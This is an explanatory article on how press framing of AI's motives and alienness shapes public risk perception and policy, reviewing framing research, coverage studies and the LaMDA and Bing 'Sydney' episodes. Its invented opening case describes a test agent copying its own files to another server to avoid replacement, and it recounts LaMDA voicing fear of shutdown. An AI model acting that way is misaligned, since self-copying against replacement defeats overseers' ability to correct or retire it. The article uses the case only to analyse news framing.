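# How press coverage of AI's motives and alienness affects public and policy views of AI risk

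## News frames and the ways AI is described

Journalists describe artificial intelligence (AI) in several competing ways. Some write about AI systems as if they had wishes, plans or feelings, some as alien minds that nobody can understand, and others as ordinary software whose dangers are largely invented. Communication scholars, psychologists and pollsters study how these descriptions affect people's views of how dangerous AI is (their risk perception) and how far governments should restrain it (their regulatory appetite), and whether officials take notice. Research on AI news borrows most of its concepts from older studies of political news, and has had some of the same disappointing results.

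### One event under four headlines

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. An AI company tests an agent, a program that can operate a computer by itself over many steps. Engineers put the agent in charge of a mock web service and instruct it to keep the service running whatever happens. They then let it come across a message announcing that a newer version will replace it that evening. In 12 of 100 runs the agent copies its own files to a second server. When an engineer asks about the copy, the agent produces an apology. The engineers cannot explain why those 12 runs differ from the other 88. The company publishes all of this, and four newspapers run the story:

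- "AI tried to save itself from deletion"
- "Remorseful AI owns up to secret copy"
- "Makers baffled as machine slips beyond their reach"
- "AI 'escape' was a stunt its own makers staged"

"AI tried to save itself" is motive framing, in which the reporter describes the system as having goals or desires. Readers will attribute its behavior to a wish to survive and tend to blame the system. The natural remedy is then to control it, with stronger locks or an off switch. The story leaves out the engineers' instruction to keep the service running, which may well explain why the system copied itself.

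The headline about remorse is an example of caring framing, in which reporters describe a system as feeling concern or regret for people, or as lacking it, as in "cold-blooded chatbot." This presents the event as one party's failure to treat another well. Reporters still blame the machine, even when they portray it as sorry, and a reader might reasonably conclude that it needs to be taught better values.

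Alien framing presents AI as autonomous, opaque and separate from the people who build it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari sums up the idea in the phrase "alien intelligence". In the third headline the cause is unknown, so nobody in particular is at fault, and the only obvious remedies are to isolate the system or stop work on it.

The "stunt" headline is an example of dismissive framing, which treats AI's abilities or dangers as illusion, marketing or hoax. In this frame, the company caused the event and is to blame, and the remedy is to ignore the story or police the company's publicity. The reporter includes the engineers' instruction but leaves out that nobody told the agent to copy anything.

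Motive and caring framing both depend on anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine with words normally used of people, such as "wants" or "admits". The Associated Press has issued advice to reporters on such wording. Alien framing does not need anthropomorphic language, since a writer can make a system sound remote and ungovernable without saying that it wants anything.

### What a frame does

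Much of this research uses political communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. "Salient" means noticeable and easy to remember. Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side.

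A frame need not serve all four functions. "AI tried to save itself from deletion" gives a cause and the beginnings of a moral judgment but leaves the remedy to the reader. What a reporter omits can matter as much as what the story includes, because readers who see one interpretation and no facts about any other will mostly reason with that one. Labels can strengthen an interpretation further. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, observed that once a term is widely accepted, speakers who choose another risk losing credibility or even being misunderstood. For example, it is hard to discuss a chatbot's false statements without the word "hallucination".

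Entman also warned that finding a frame in an article does not establish that it influenced anyone, because salience depends on readers' existing ideas as well as on the text. Somebody who already believes that AI companies exaggerate may read "AI tried to save itself" as an advertisement. The warning applies to every count of frames in news text.

### Same facts in other words, or other facts

Researchers use "framing" for two things, and experiments on AI news are hard to interpret without distinguishing them. Equivalency framing means stating the same fact in different but logically equivalent ways, and emphasis framing means stressing different aspects of an issue.

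The standard example of equivalency framing is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programs. Program A would save 200. Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. Other participants read the same options described as deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this second group chose the certain option.

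The result of the invented AI test can also be stated in two equivalent ways, that the agent copied its files in 12 of 100 runs or that it left them alone in 88. But *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025), an encyclopedia entry, cites work showing that a speaker's choice between two logically equal statements can itself convey information. A reporter who leads with the 88 runs hints that there is little to worry about, and readers who take the hint are not being irrational.

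The four headlines are examples of emphasis framing, as are most of the frames researchers test. Brugman and a colleague systematically reviewed political framing experiments and found that about nine in ten of the frames were emphasis frames. These resemble real journalism much more closely than frames that present one number in two ways, since reporters seldom face that choice. But their effects are harder to interpret. If readers of the "stunt" story worry less than readers of the "save itself" story, the tone may have moved them, or they may have learned about the engineers' instruction, which is a good reason to worry less. Some scholars have wanted to drop emphasis frames from framing research for this reason. Brugman thinks both kinds deserve study, provided researchers make clear which one they are using.

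Experiments on humanlike wording fall somewhere between equivalency framing and emphasis framing. As in an equivalency experiment, the researcher changes only the wording, for example by swapping "the AI wanted to keep running" for "the program continued to run". But the two sentences are not equivalent, because the first also claims that the machine has a desire. A reader who becomes more worried on reading it has responded to that claim, whether or not it is true. Results from one kind of framing do not automatically apply to the other.

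In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of the kind of material a layperson finds online. The researchers chose texts about risk and varied their use of humanlike language. Reading about risk may itself change people's answers, so the effect of the wording has to be measured by comparing packets that differ only in wording. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) instead varied the slant, giving participants favorable or unfavorable newspaper articles about robots that work beside people in factories. Participants rated the favorable articles more positively, especially on emotional scales. These ratings confirm that participants noticed the slant, but they do not measure whether it changed participants' views of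 the robots.

### How much attention a subject gets

A subject has to be in the news before a news frame can affect how people see it. Agenda-setting is the idea that people learn which issues are important from the amount and prominence of coverage, whatever opinions they form about those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced it in 1972 with a study of the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what most concerned them, and compared the answers with the news those voters could have seen. The voters' ranking of issues closely matched the ranking in the news.

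The literature has since grown to more than 300 studies, McCombs reports in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*. Most comparisons of how the media and the public rank issues find correlations of +0.50 or better, where +1 is a perfect match. McCombs interprets these correlations as media influence, but correlation alone cannot establish that, because a war or recession raises an issue in both rankings at once. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder found stronger evidence in laboratory experiments that varied the television news people saw. Viewers who saw heavy coverage of inflation, for example, gave more weight to the president's record on inflation when they judged the president overall.

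McCombs extends agenda-setting from issues to their attributes, which brings it close to emphasis framing. In a Japanese study, the prominence of eight aspects of global environmental problems in newspapers correlated at +0.78 with how Tokyo residents thought about them. On this account, heavy coverage of AI could raise public attention to AI in general, while heavy coverage of machines that resist their makers could raise attention to that aspect and perhaps draw it away from jobs or privacy.

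The effect is strongest among people who find a subject relevant and feel unsure about it, a combination McCombs calls a high need for orientation. For newspapers, the correlation between media and public priorities was +0.68 in that group and +0.29 among people with a low need. Many readers seem likely to have a high need for orientation on AI, though that is an inference from the theory. Heavy coverage does not guarantee the effect. McCombs cites the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal of 1998, when saturation coverage failed to persuade most Americans that the affair was a fair measure of how the president was governing.

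### Why people see minds in machines

Reporters can easily make a machine sound like a person, since people already attribute human traits to cars, storms and gods without prompting. The most influential psychological account, *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), explains anthropomorphism by three factors. The first is knowledge. People know human minds best, starting with their own, and draw on that knowledge when something unfamiliar resembles a human. The second is effectance, the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. A machine that behaves unexpectedly makes people uneasy, and "it wants to get out" gives them an explanation. The third is the need for company, which leads lonely people in particular to find it in objects and animals.

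Research on robots has added detail on the knowledge factor. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 paper, collects evidence that a humanlike shape, voice or gesture prompts people to apply what they know about themselves. Newspaper readers usually encounter none of these cues and see only the reporter's description and, for a chatbot, some fluent first-person sentences. The effectance factor suggests that alien framing can also encourage anthropomorphism. When a reporter stresses that nobody understands the machine, readers feel a greater need for an explanation, and a humanlike motive is the easiest one to think of.

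People differ in how readily they attribute human qualities to nonhuman things. According to *Who Sees Human?*, a 2010 paper in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, this tendency is a stable personal trait, and it predicts how much moral concern, responsibility and trust people extend to a nonhuman agent. The same headline may therefore affect two readers differently, even if neither has formed an opinion about AI.

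Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, found that people's ratings of 18 mental capacities fell into two groups, "experience" and "agency". Experience included hunger, fear, pain, desire and joy, while agency included self-control, memory, planning and thought. The study analyzed 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including an infant, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and the sociable robot Kismet. Each survey covered a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or a personal judgment, such as which character more deserved punishment. People thought characters they rated higher on agency were more deserving of punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). How painful they would find it to harm a character was more closely correlated with its experience rating (0.85, against 0.26 for agency).

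If the pattern holds for AI, a story about a system that plans and conceals should lead readers to hold the machine responsible, while a story about a system that suffers should lead them to protect it. Motive framing and caring framing could then have different effects, even though both are anthropomorphic. The fit is imperfect because these data class desire as experience, so "the AI wanted to live" attributes both a motive and an experience. They also class recognizing other people's emotions as agency, so a chatbot that correctly detects a user's sadness has not shown any feeling. The evidence is also thin for this purpose, since it comes from volunteers rating 13 characters, one of them a robot, long before fluent chatbots existed.

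### Mind and stakes are separate scales

Humanlike language and alarm vary independently in news stories about AI, though commentators often treat them as the same fault. Stories differ in how much mind they attribute to the machine, from none to a full inner life, and in how serious they make the consequences. "My chatbot gets jealous" attributes a lot of mind to the machine but has trivial stakes, while "Software fault could black out a continent" has enormous stakes and no mention of a mind. An experimenter who compares a frightening story about a scheming AI with a calm one about a spreadsheet has changed both factors at once and cannot tell which one affected the answers.

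Hype framing concerns the scale of the stakes. It overstates what AI can do or what depends on it, in either a hopeful way (every cancer cured within five years) or a fearful one. One story can easily produce both hope and fear. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 American survey in which AI news use could generate trust and fear at the same time. A single scale from "for AI" to "against AI" would not capture both responses.

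Whether a story is hype or dismissal depends on the facts. Suppose another laboratory repeats the invented test without the order to keep the service running. If the copying disappears, the "stunt" headline was unfair about the first laboratory's motives but roughly right about the machine. If the agent still copies itself in 12 runs out of 100, the headline was wrong, however sober its tone. A content analyst who codes a story as dismissive has recorded how the reporter treated a danger, not whether the danger was real.

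### From coverage to policy

The claim that coverage shapes AI policy assumes that reporters describe AI in some way, that readers notice and absorb the description, that this changes their opinions, and that officials respond to the change. Each of these steps needs its own kind of study.

Content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by people or software, can show what readers had the chance to see, but it is easy to do badly. Entman complained that coders often tally positive and negative statements by giving every statement the same weight, even though a headline affects readers more than a remark in the last paragraph.

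Researchers usually study how a text affects readers through survey experiments, in which they show randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. It found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects in the more realistic studies where participants met competing frames, and negligible effects on behavior. The small effects under competing frames are important for AI because a reader may well see the same incident described first as "AI tried to save itself" and later as a "stunt."

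Effects on opinion can be even smaller outside surveys. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments run with Focus Online, a large German news site, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Each had more than 3,000 participants and compared the effects of true and false stories. Which story people read had large effects on their factual beliefs but approximately none, at least in the short term, on their political attitudes or policy preferences. The experiments varied accuracy rather than framing and did not cover AI, so they do not refute the framing experiments, but they make it risky to assume that people who learn something alarming will then want a law.

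Repeated polls can follow opinion over months or years, which no single experiment can, but coverage and events change together. If concern about AI rises after a month of stories about a dangerous system, either the stories or the system itself may have caused the rise. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that differences in coverage across Europe go with differences in opinion, but this doesn't establish that coverage shapes opinion, since editors also write to suit their readers. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects on randomly chosen dates, so that outside events could not explain what followed. Discussion of each broad policy area on Twitter rose by about 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume, or 13,166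 extra posts over the week. The study measured how much people discussed a subject, which is closer to agenda-setting than to persuasion.

Testing the last link, the effect on policy, calls for a field experiment on officials. Researchers send randomly chosen legislators or their staff different versions of a briefing, a poll result or a letter from a constituent, and record who replies, who agrees to a meeting and what position they take. These responses are much easier to record than changes in law, but even a clear effect on them does not show an effect on policy.

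Politicians also influence the press. They compete with one another and with journalists over how the news frames an issue, and Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power". Before the 1991 Gulf War, he argued, American leaders had tacitly agreed not to propose negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so news coverage presented only two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably to follow. Critics who wanted a third option got little coverage and so won few supporters, and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. Officials and AI companies likewise supply much of the material reporters use on AI, so when coverage and policy later agree, the same people may have shaped both.

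## Newspaper coverage of AI before ChatGPT

The first systematic counts of newspaper coverage already showed companies' influence on AI news. These studies describe the press and the public before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, when few readers had talked with a capable AI system. Newspapers of that period treated AI mainly as a business story, and their tone became more clearly negative only later. Yet surveys from the same years found considerable fear of AI.

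### What the first studies counted

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five large US dailies for articles published between January 2009 and September 2018 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". They sampled 399 of them in proportion to each newspaper's and each year's share of the total, and three graduate students coded the sample by hand. *The New York Times* published more of the articles than the other four papers together, so the results depend heavily on its coverage.

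Business was the main subject of 143 articles, and science and technology was the main subject of 96. Almost two thirds of the articles cited someone from a company, and 29 percent cited a scientist. Reporters seldom quoted politicians or officials, though they did so more often from 2015.

According to the paper's abstract, the articles discussed benefits more often than risks, but the margin was small. By one count, 53 percent of the articles discussed a benefit and 48 percent a risk. The researchers also sorted the articles into groups, in which 96 discussed only benefits, 89 only risks, 99 both and 115 neither. Those groups add up to 195 articles with benefits and 188 with risks. The favorable slant came mostly from business stories, of which 51 discussed only benefits and 15 only risks.

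Reporters wrote about misuse, job losses and privacy more concretely than about any benefit, but gave little detail on threats to human existence or on machines running out of control. Ethics appeared in 8 percent of the 2017 articles and 27 percent of those from 2018, usually as a general worry in the opening or closing lines.

British coverage depended on companies in a similar way. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, analyzed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles dealt with new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, the Reuters Institute's press release about the factsheet. The products included running shoes and sex robots. About a third of the sources came from industry,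 mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was six times as many as from government and nearly twice as many as from universities.

Brennen and Nielsen concluded that outlets often amplified companies' self-interested claims and presented AI as a private commercial matter with little apparent role for public action. *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a follow-up article, argues that outlets also shape what people expect of AI through the sources they choose and the comparisons they draw. But relying on industry does not always make coverage positive. The entrepreneur Elon Musk, then one of the best-known people warning about AI, appeared in 12 percent of the British articles.

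The largest of the early studies used software to sort 3,098 articles into 14 groups, such as healthcare, weapons and governance. The articles were published between January 2010 and May 2021 in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and the technology outlets *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. The software gave more weight to words that were frequent in an article and rare elsewhere, then grouped articles with similar vocabulary. Two people coded 210 articles by hand as a check and agreed with the software about 90 percent of the time. The researchers called the groups frames, but they are closer to subjects, since an article about AI in hospitals may praise the technology or condemn it.

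Governance articles rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and coverage as a whole became more critical. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of four dangers: biased data, surveillance, cyberattacks and disinformation. Bias was the most common. These were the only risks on the researchers' list of search phrases, so the software could not have detected growing fear of machines escaping control. That fear does seem to have grown. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found that optimism consistently outweighed pessimism, but that worries about losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s. Their study is summarized in *From Skynet to Siri*, a University of Delaware master's thesis (Obozintsev, 2018).

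The measure of tone is harder to interpret. The software scored each article by comparing its vocabulary with a list of positive and negative words, and "bias" was among the most frequent negative ones. A sober report on a biased hiring program would lower its score. Average scores were slightly negative for *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* and slightly positive for *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Journalists may have become more skeptical over the decade, or they may have had more failures to report.

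### A worried public

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. The market research company GfK ran the panel for the BBC. Respondents who had heard of AI read eight statements about what it might do, four meant as hopes and four as fears. They marked which ones they had come across in the media or in conversation, rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and judged how likely it was to come true. The table counts ratings of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement.

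| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Make people over-reliant and replace them | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Lead people to prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
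| Let people live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

Only two of the eight statements excited more people than they worried. The researchers also asked people to describe AI to a friend in their own words, and 7.7 percent of the answers expressed anxiety, with or without a definition. Some were a single word, such as "creepy". American polls found similar unease. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll that Obozintsev cites, 44 percent of respondents were somewhat or very worried that AI could threaten humanity.

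The contrast with the newspapers is less sharp than it first appears, because people can welcome new AI products while dreading the prospect of computers overtaking humanity. The public was most hopeful about AI making life easier, which is the benefit that business coverage mostly promoted. The survey's wording also matters. Cave and colleagues labeled the third statement in the table "Uprising", but respondents saw only the sentence "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which they could find worrying without imagining a revolt.

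### Where the fear may have come from

Films are a likely source of public ideas about AI. A quarter of the 622 people who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, which is how films usually show it. But only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and only two named *The Terminator*. This is weak evidence against the influence of films, because the question asked what AI was, not where people had got their ideas. Men were more familiar than women with the idea of computers becoming more powerful than people (48 percent against 39). Cave and colleagues suggest that science fiction, which publishers and studios long aimed at adolescent boys, may explain the difference.

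British tabloids often illustrated even harmless AI news with a picture of the Terminator robot. Survey results count against these pictures having spread the fear that machines will overtake people. Among poorer and less educated respondents, whom the researchers associated with tabloid reading, 39 percent had heard of the idea, compared with 47 percent of better-off respondents. However, the survey did not ask which newspapers people read, and someone can have heard of an idea without fearing it.

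Readers may have remembered a few vivid stories longer than hundreds of product announcements. Jones (2015), in *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, collected 340 articles that four English-language newspapers published online in 2014 and focused on the 105 that discussed AI's possible consequences at length. Their headlines included "Beware killer robots" and "Is this the way the world ends". One *New York Times* article began by reporting that robots had caused at least 33 deaths and injuries in American workplaces over 30 years. Nine days later, the *Sydney Morning Herald* explained that most of the deaths came from human error in maintaining or approaching the robots.

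Jones chose these articles because they argued about AI's consequences, so they show what a reader could have remembered but not how common such alarm was. But in an older survey by Dodd and colleagues, which Obozintsev also summarizes, only 6 percent of people who described a recent media story about AI recalled a negative portrayal, while about 44 percent recalled a positive one and the rest a neutral one. Neither study checked whether people who remembered frightening stories were more afraid.

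The fear may also have had little to do with AI coverage. In the UK survey, 62 percent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and their answers were unrelated to which of the eight ideas they had heard. Asked to explain, many complained about companies and politicians in general. "Who is going to ask me?" one wrote. Distrust of the people in charge seems to me the most plausible of these explanations, but the survey did not show that those who felt powerless were also the most fearful.

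The press may also have contributed to it, since coverage that presents AI as a matter for companies gives readers little reason to think anyone wants their opinion.

Respondents also seemed to react more to what a statement described than to its wording. The "perfect friend" statement was worded entirely favorably, yet it worried nearly three times as many people as it excited. Cave and colleagues took this to suggest that many people respond according to their existing attitudes, however a story presents the issue. If that is right, news frames should have only modest effects on readers.

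### An early experiment on readers

Obozintsev's thesis counted frames and tested them. Obozintsev searched three newspapers and CNN for items from 2007 to 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening, and randomly chose 64. The coding used eight frames that the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet had compiled for science news, and an item could contain several. The "social progress" frame, which stresses benefits to society, appeared in 43 items, or 67 percent (given as 57 in the thesis). The "Pandora's Box" frame, which stresses a technology's dangers and the chance of it running out of control, appeared in 21. The Pandora's Box count is unreliable because two coders working separately agreed on that frame little more often than chance would predict.

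Nine of the 64 items referred to fictional AI, usually the Terminator or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Five of the nine also used the Pandora's Box frame. Some readers may therefore have encountered film portrayals of AI through the news, which makes it hard to treat fiction and journalism as competing explanations for fear of AI.

In March 2018, Obozintsev edited a *New York Times* article about software that recognizes human emotions into four versions for the experiment. One added passages about benefits, such as better medical treatment, and another added passages about dangers, such as insurers raising fees for customers who seemed depressed. A third contained both, and the fourth had only the neutral introduction. Each student read one randomly assigned version, then answered questions about emotions, safety, AI's effect on society and several other opinions.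 About 300 students at one university received invitations, and the thesis reports 176 completed questionnaires, though its statistical tests imply about 184.

Neither frame changed any of the answers on its own. The only significant result was for hope and enthusiasm, where the effect of one frame depended on whether the other was present (p = 0.03). Obozintsev interprets this as a benefit of two-sided articles, which may seem more credible to people who already have worries. Chance explains the result at least as well, because the thesis tested about a dozen outcomes for three effects each, and with that many tests one or two will usually look significant even if the articles have no effect.

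The lack of other effects is not strong evidence that framing fails. With around 45 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed the small effects that Amsalem and Zoizner found to be typical when people see competing frames. Obozintsev did not check that the students had read the article. Most of the students were white women, and all were taking communication courses. The "Pandora's Box" passages described people misusing a tool, so the experiment did not test a story about a machine with its own aims. Later experiments have tested stronger material on larger groups.

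When Obozintsev asked students an open-ended question about what came to mind when they heard about AI, most described a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. One answered "robot apocalypse", and others named Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films. A short article about emotion-reading gadgets was unlikely to change that view.

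### The LaMDA story of June 2022

In June 2022, *The Washington Post* published *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), about Blake Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI organization. Lemoine had begun talking with LaMDA, an experimental Google chatbot, the previous fall to test it for hate speech. He had come to believe that it was sentient, or able to feel.

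The evidence was a transcript in which LaMDA wrote that it had a deep fear of being turned off. Lemoine introduced the comparison with death by asking whether that would be "something like death", and the chatbot answered that it would be "exactly like death for me". The newsletter writer Max Read recorded that excerpts circulated widely on Twitter soon after the *Post* story. Lemoine (2022) explained in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that he had combined several chat sessions, and that he and a collaborator had edited some of their own prompts but none of LaMDA's replies. Readers who saw only excerpts could easily have missed this.

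Tiku's headline attributed the idea to Lemoine with the word "thinks". Some retellings were looser. *Google Engineer Makes Alarming Claim About Chatbot* (Johnson, 2022) opened with the question "Have our computer overlords arrived?" and a few sentences later reported that AI specialists appeared to side with Google. When Lemoine denied having hired a lawyer for LaMDA, *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) ran under a headline ending "the bot hired the lawyer". This is a clear case of motive framing, and it made Lemoine's account look like a fact about the machine.

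Google and AI researchers quickly and almost unanimously dismissed Blake Lemoine's claim that Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google told the *Post* that there was no evidence for this and "lots of evidence against it", and the newsletter report *LaMDA Comes Alive?* repeated the reply. Kahn (2022) began *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* by reporting that AI researchers could agree on one thing, that "Blake Lemoine is wrong."

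Some reporters who rejected the claim that LaMDA was sentient still raised concerns about the technology. According to the headline of Kahn's article, the affair also exposed "big problems in the field", and Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy* described other problems with the model as more pressing.

Accounts of why Google suspended Lemoine also differed. BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022) attributed the suspension to a breach of confidentiality rules. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* cited the hiring of a lawyer, which Lemoine disputed, and a conversation with a member of the House Judiciary Committee. *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022) linked the suspension to the publication of the transcripts. Headlines that placed the suspension "after" the claim let readers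 think that Google had punished an employee for a belief, or for revealing a secret.

Google fired Lemoine in July. Prater covered the dismissal under a headline that again compared the chatbot to a child who knew physics. The article also included Lemoine's complaint that the chatbot was racist and biased.

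## Newspaper coverage after ChatGPT and the image of an alien AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Over the next six months, a sample of ten European and American newspapers published more than five times as many headlines about AI as in the six months before. Several research teams have since measured how coverage changed, and they agree that a larger share of it was about danger. They found much less evidence that reporters in general began to describe AI as an alien mind, although some of the best-known stories of 2023 did.

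### Sydney, Harari and the extinction statement

In February 2023, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, who had been dismissive of Blake Lemoine, spent two hours talking with a chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine Bing, using OpenAI's technology. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) reported that the chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The *Times* published the transcript under a headline that quoted the chatbot, "I Want to Be Alive."

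The transcript shows how much of that line came from the questions. Early on, Roose asked whether the chatbot wished it could change any of its rules, and it said no. Roose then introduced the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people repress, and the chatbot replied that it did not know whether it had one. Roose suggested that such a self might wish to change its rules, and asked for a description "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot opened its reply with a reminder that this was just an experiment and the words "If I have a shadow self". The headline left out that condition, which came before the wish to be alive. As with LaMDA and death, the questioner introduced the idea that made the news. The declarations of love are harder to explain this way, because Roose did not ask for them and kept trying to change the subject.

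Roose attributed the conversation to "earthly, computational forces — not ethereal alien ones" and did not conclude that the chatbot was alive. He guessed that the model had drawn on science fiction or followed the lead of his questions. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) explained the same transcript by comparing it to improvised theater, where an actor accepts whatever a partner proposes and builds on it. But Roose also wrote that people may never know exactly why such models respond as they do, and that he had felt AI cross a threshold. A reader who remembered only those remarks would have come away with most of the image of an alien AI, even though Roose had rejected that explanation.

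Other testers had similar exchanges. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reported that the chatbot had compared O'Brien, a technology reporter, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. O'Brien knew that the chatbot could not think or feel but still found the exchange deeply unsettling. Two days after Roose's column, *ChatGPT Bing OpenAI Microsoft race to reassure public after unnerving AI interactions* (Mollman, 2023) was already covering the companies' efforts to calm people down.

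The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023), the introduction to an interview with Roose, appeared five days after the column. It compared the arrival of chatbots to "the discovery of an alien intelligence" but immediately added that these systems learn from us. Harari made the same comparison that spring in an essay for *The Economist*, without that qualification. "We have just encountered an alien intelligence, here on Earth," Harari wrote, adding that it might destroy our civilization.

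On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It made an easy news story because some of the signatories were building the technology they were warning about. The statement attributed no motive to AI and did not call it alien. It also did not explain how extinction might happen, so reporters who wanted to describe the danger had to look elsewhere. Two studies that compared coverage in the months before and after ChatGPT's release collected articles only through May 31, so they include little of the reaction to the statement.

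### The AI anxiety index

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, treat the quotation from Harari's essay as a model of what is wrong with AI news. They break it into five steps: AI is alien, humans came across it rather than made it, so they do not understand it, so their responsibility for it is limited, and it may wipe them out. They call the unease that news conveys when it presents AI this way "AI anxiety". They distinguish this from negative coverage because they think the important contrast is between realistic and exaggerated accounts, whether hopeful or fearful. They cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the AI industry, who call utopian and apocalyptic stories "two sides of the same coin" because both distract the public from the harm that companies already cause.

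To measure AI anxiety, Sanguinetti and Palomo collected 1,682 headlines that ten newspapers published online between June 2022 and May 2023, 273 of them before ChatGPT and 1,409 after. They chose one national and one regional newspaper from each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany, and machine-translated the headlines into English. They used only headlines partly because clickbait appears there, and partly because the AnthroScore study, which introduced a software measure of humanlike language, had found more such language in headlines.

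The researchers scored every headline on nine features. Software checked whether AI was the one acting in the headline, and they then judged whether the verb was one normally used for people. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the headline presented AI as dehumanizing people, escaping control, making people obsolete, or being dangerous because someone could use it to kill, steal, discriminate or deceive. Another feature was how few people, places and organizations the headline named, because the researchers reasoned that a story without them hides the humans behind the technology. The rest were references to the future or to uncertainty, question marks, pronouns, certain signal words and ease of reading, several of which are typical of clickbait.

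Sanguinetti and Palomo used principal component analysis to reduce nine features of each headline to three components. They first standardized each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts a count of pronouns and a readability score on the same scale. The first component is the weighted sum of the nine features that varies most from one headline to the next. If headlines with AI as the subject also tend to have human verbs, for example, the first component will probably give both features heavy weights. The second and third components are each the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier components. The researchers added each headline's three scores and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 10.

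One of the *El País* headlines translates as "Artificial intelligence, real equality". Its component scores were −0.55, −2.80 and 0.52, which sum to −2.83, or 0.67 on the final scale. It ranks among the calm headlines mainly because it is hard to read. Three of its four words are long, which put its readability almost four standard deviations below average, while it was fairly ordinary on the other eight features.

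After ChatGPT's launch, the index rose by 10.59 percent overall. It fell by 6.82 percent in the national newspapers, where it rose only in *El País*, and rose by 61.41 percent in the regional ones. All nine features increased in the regional papers. In the national papers, six decreased, and the three that increased were mostly signs of clickbait. Regional headlines had shown less anxiety than national ones until the launch and overtook them in February. Anxiety began to fall in both groups in March.

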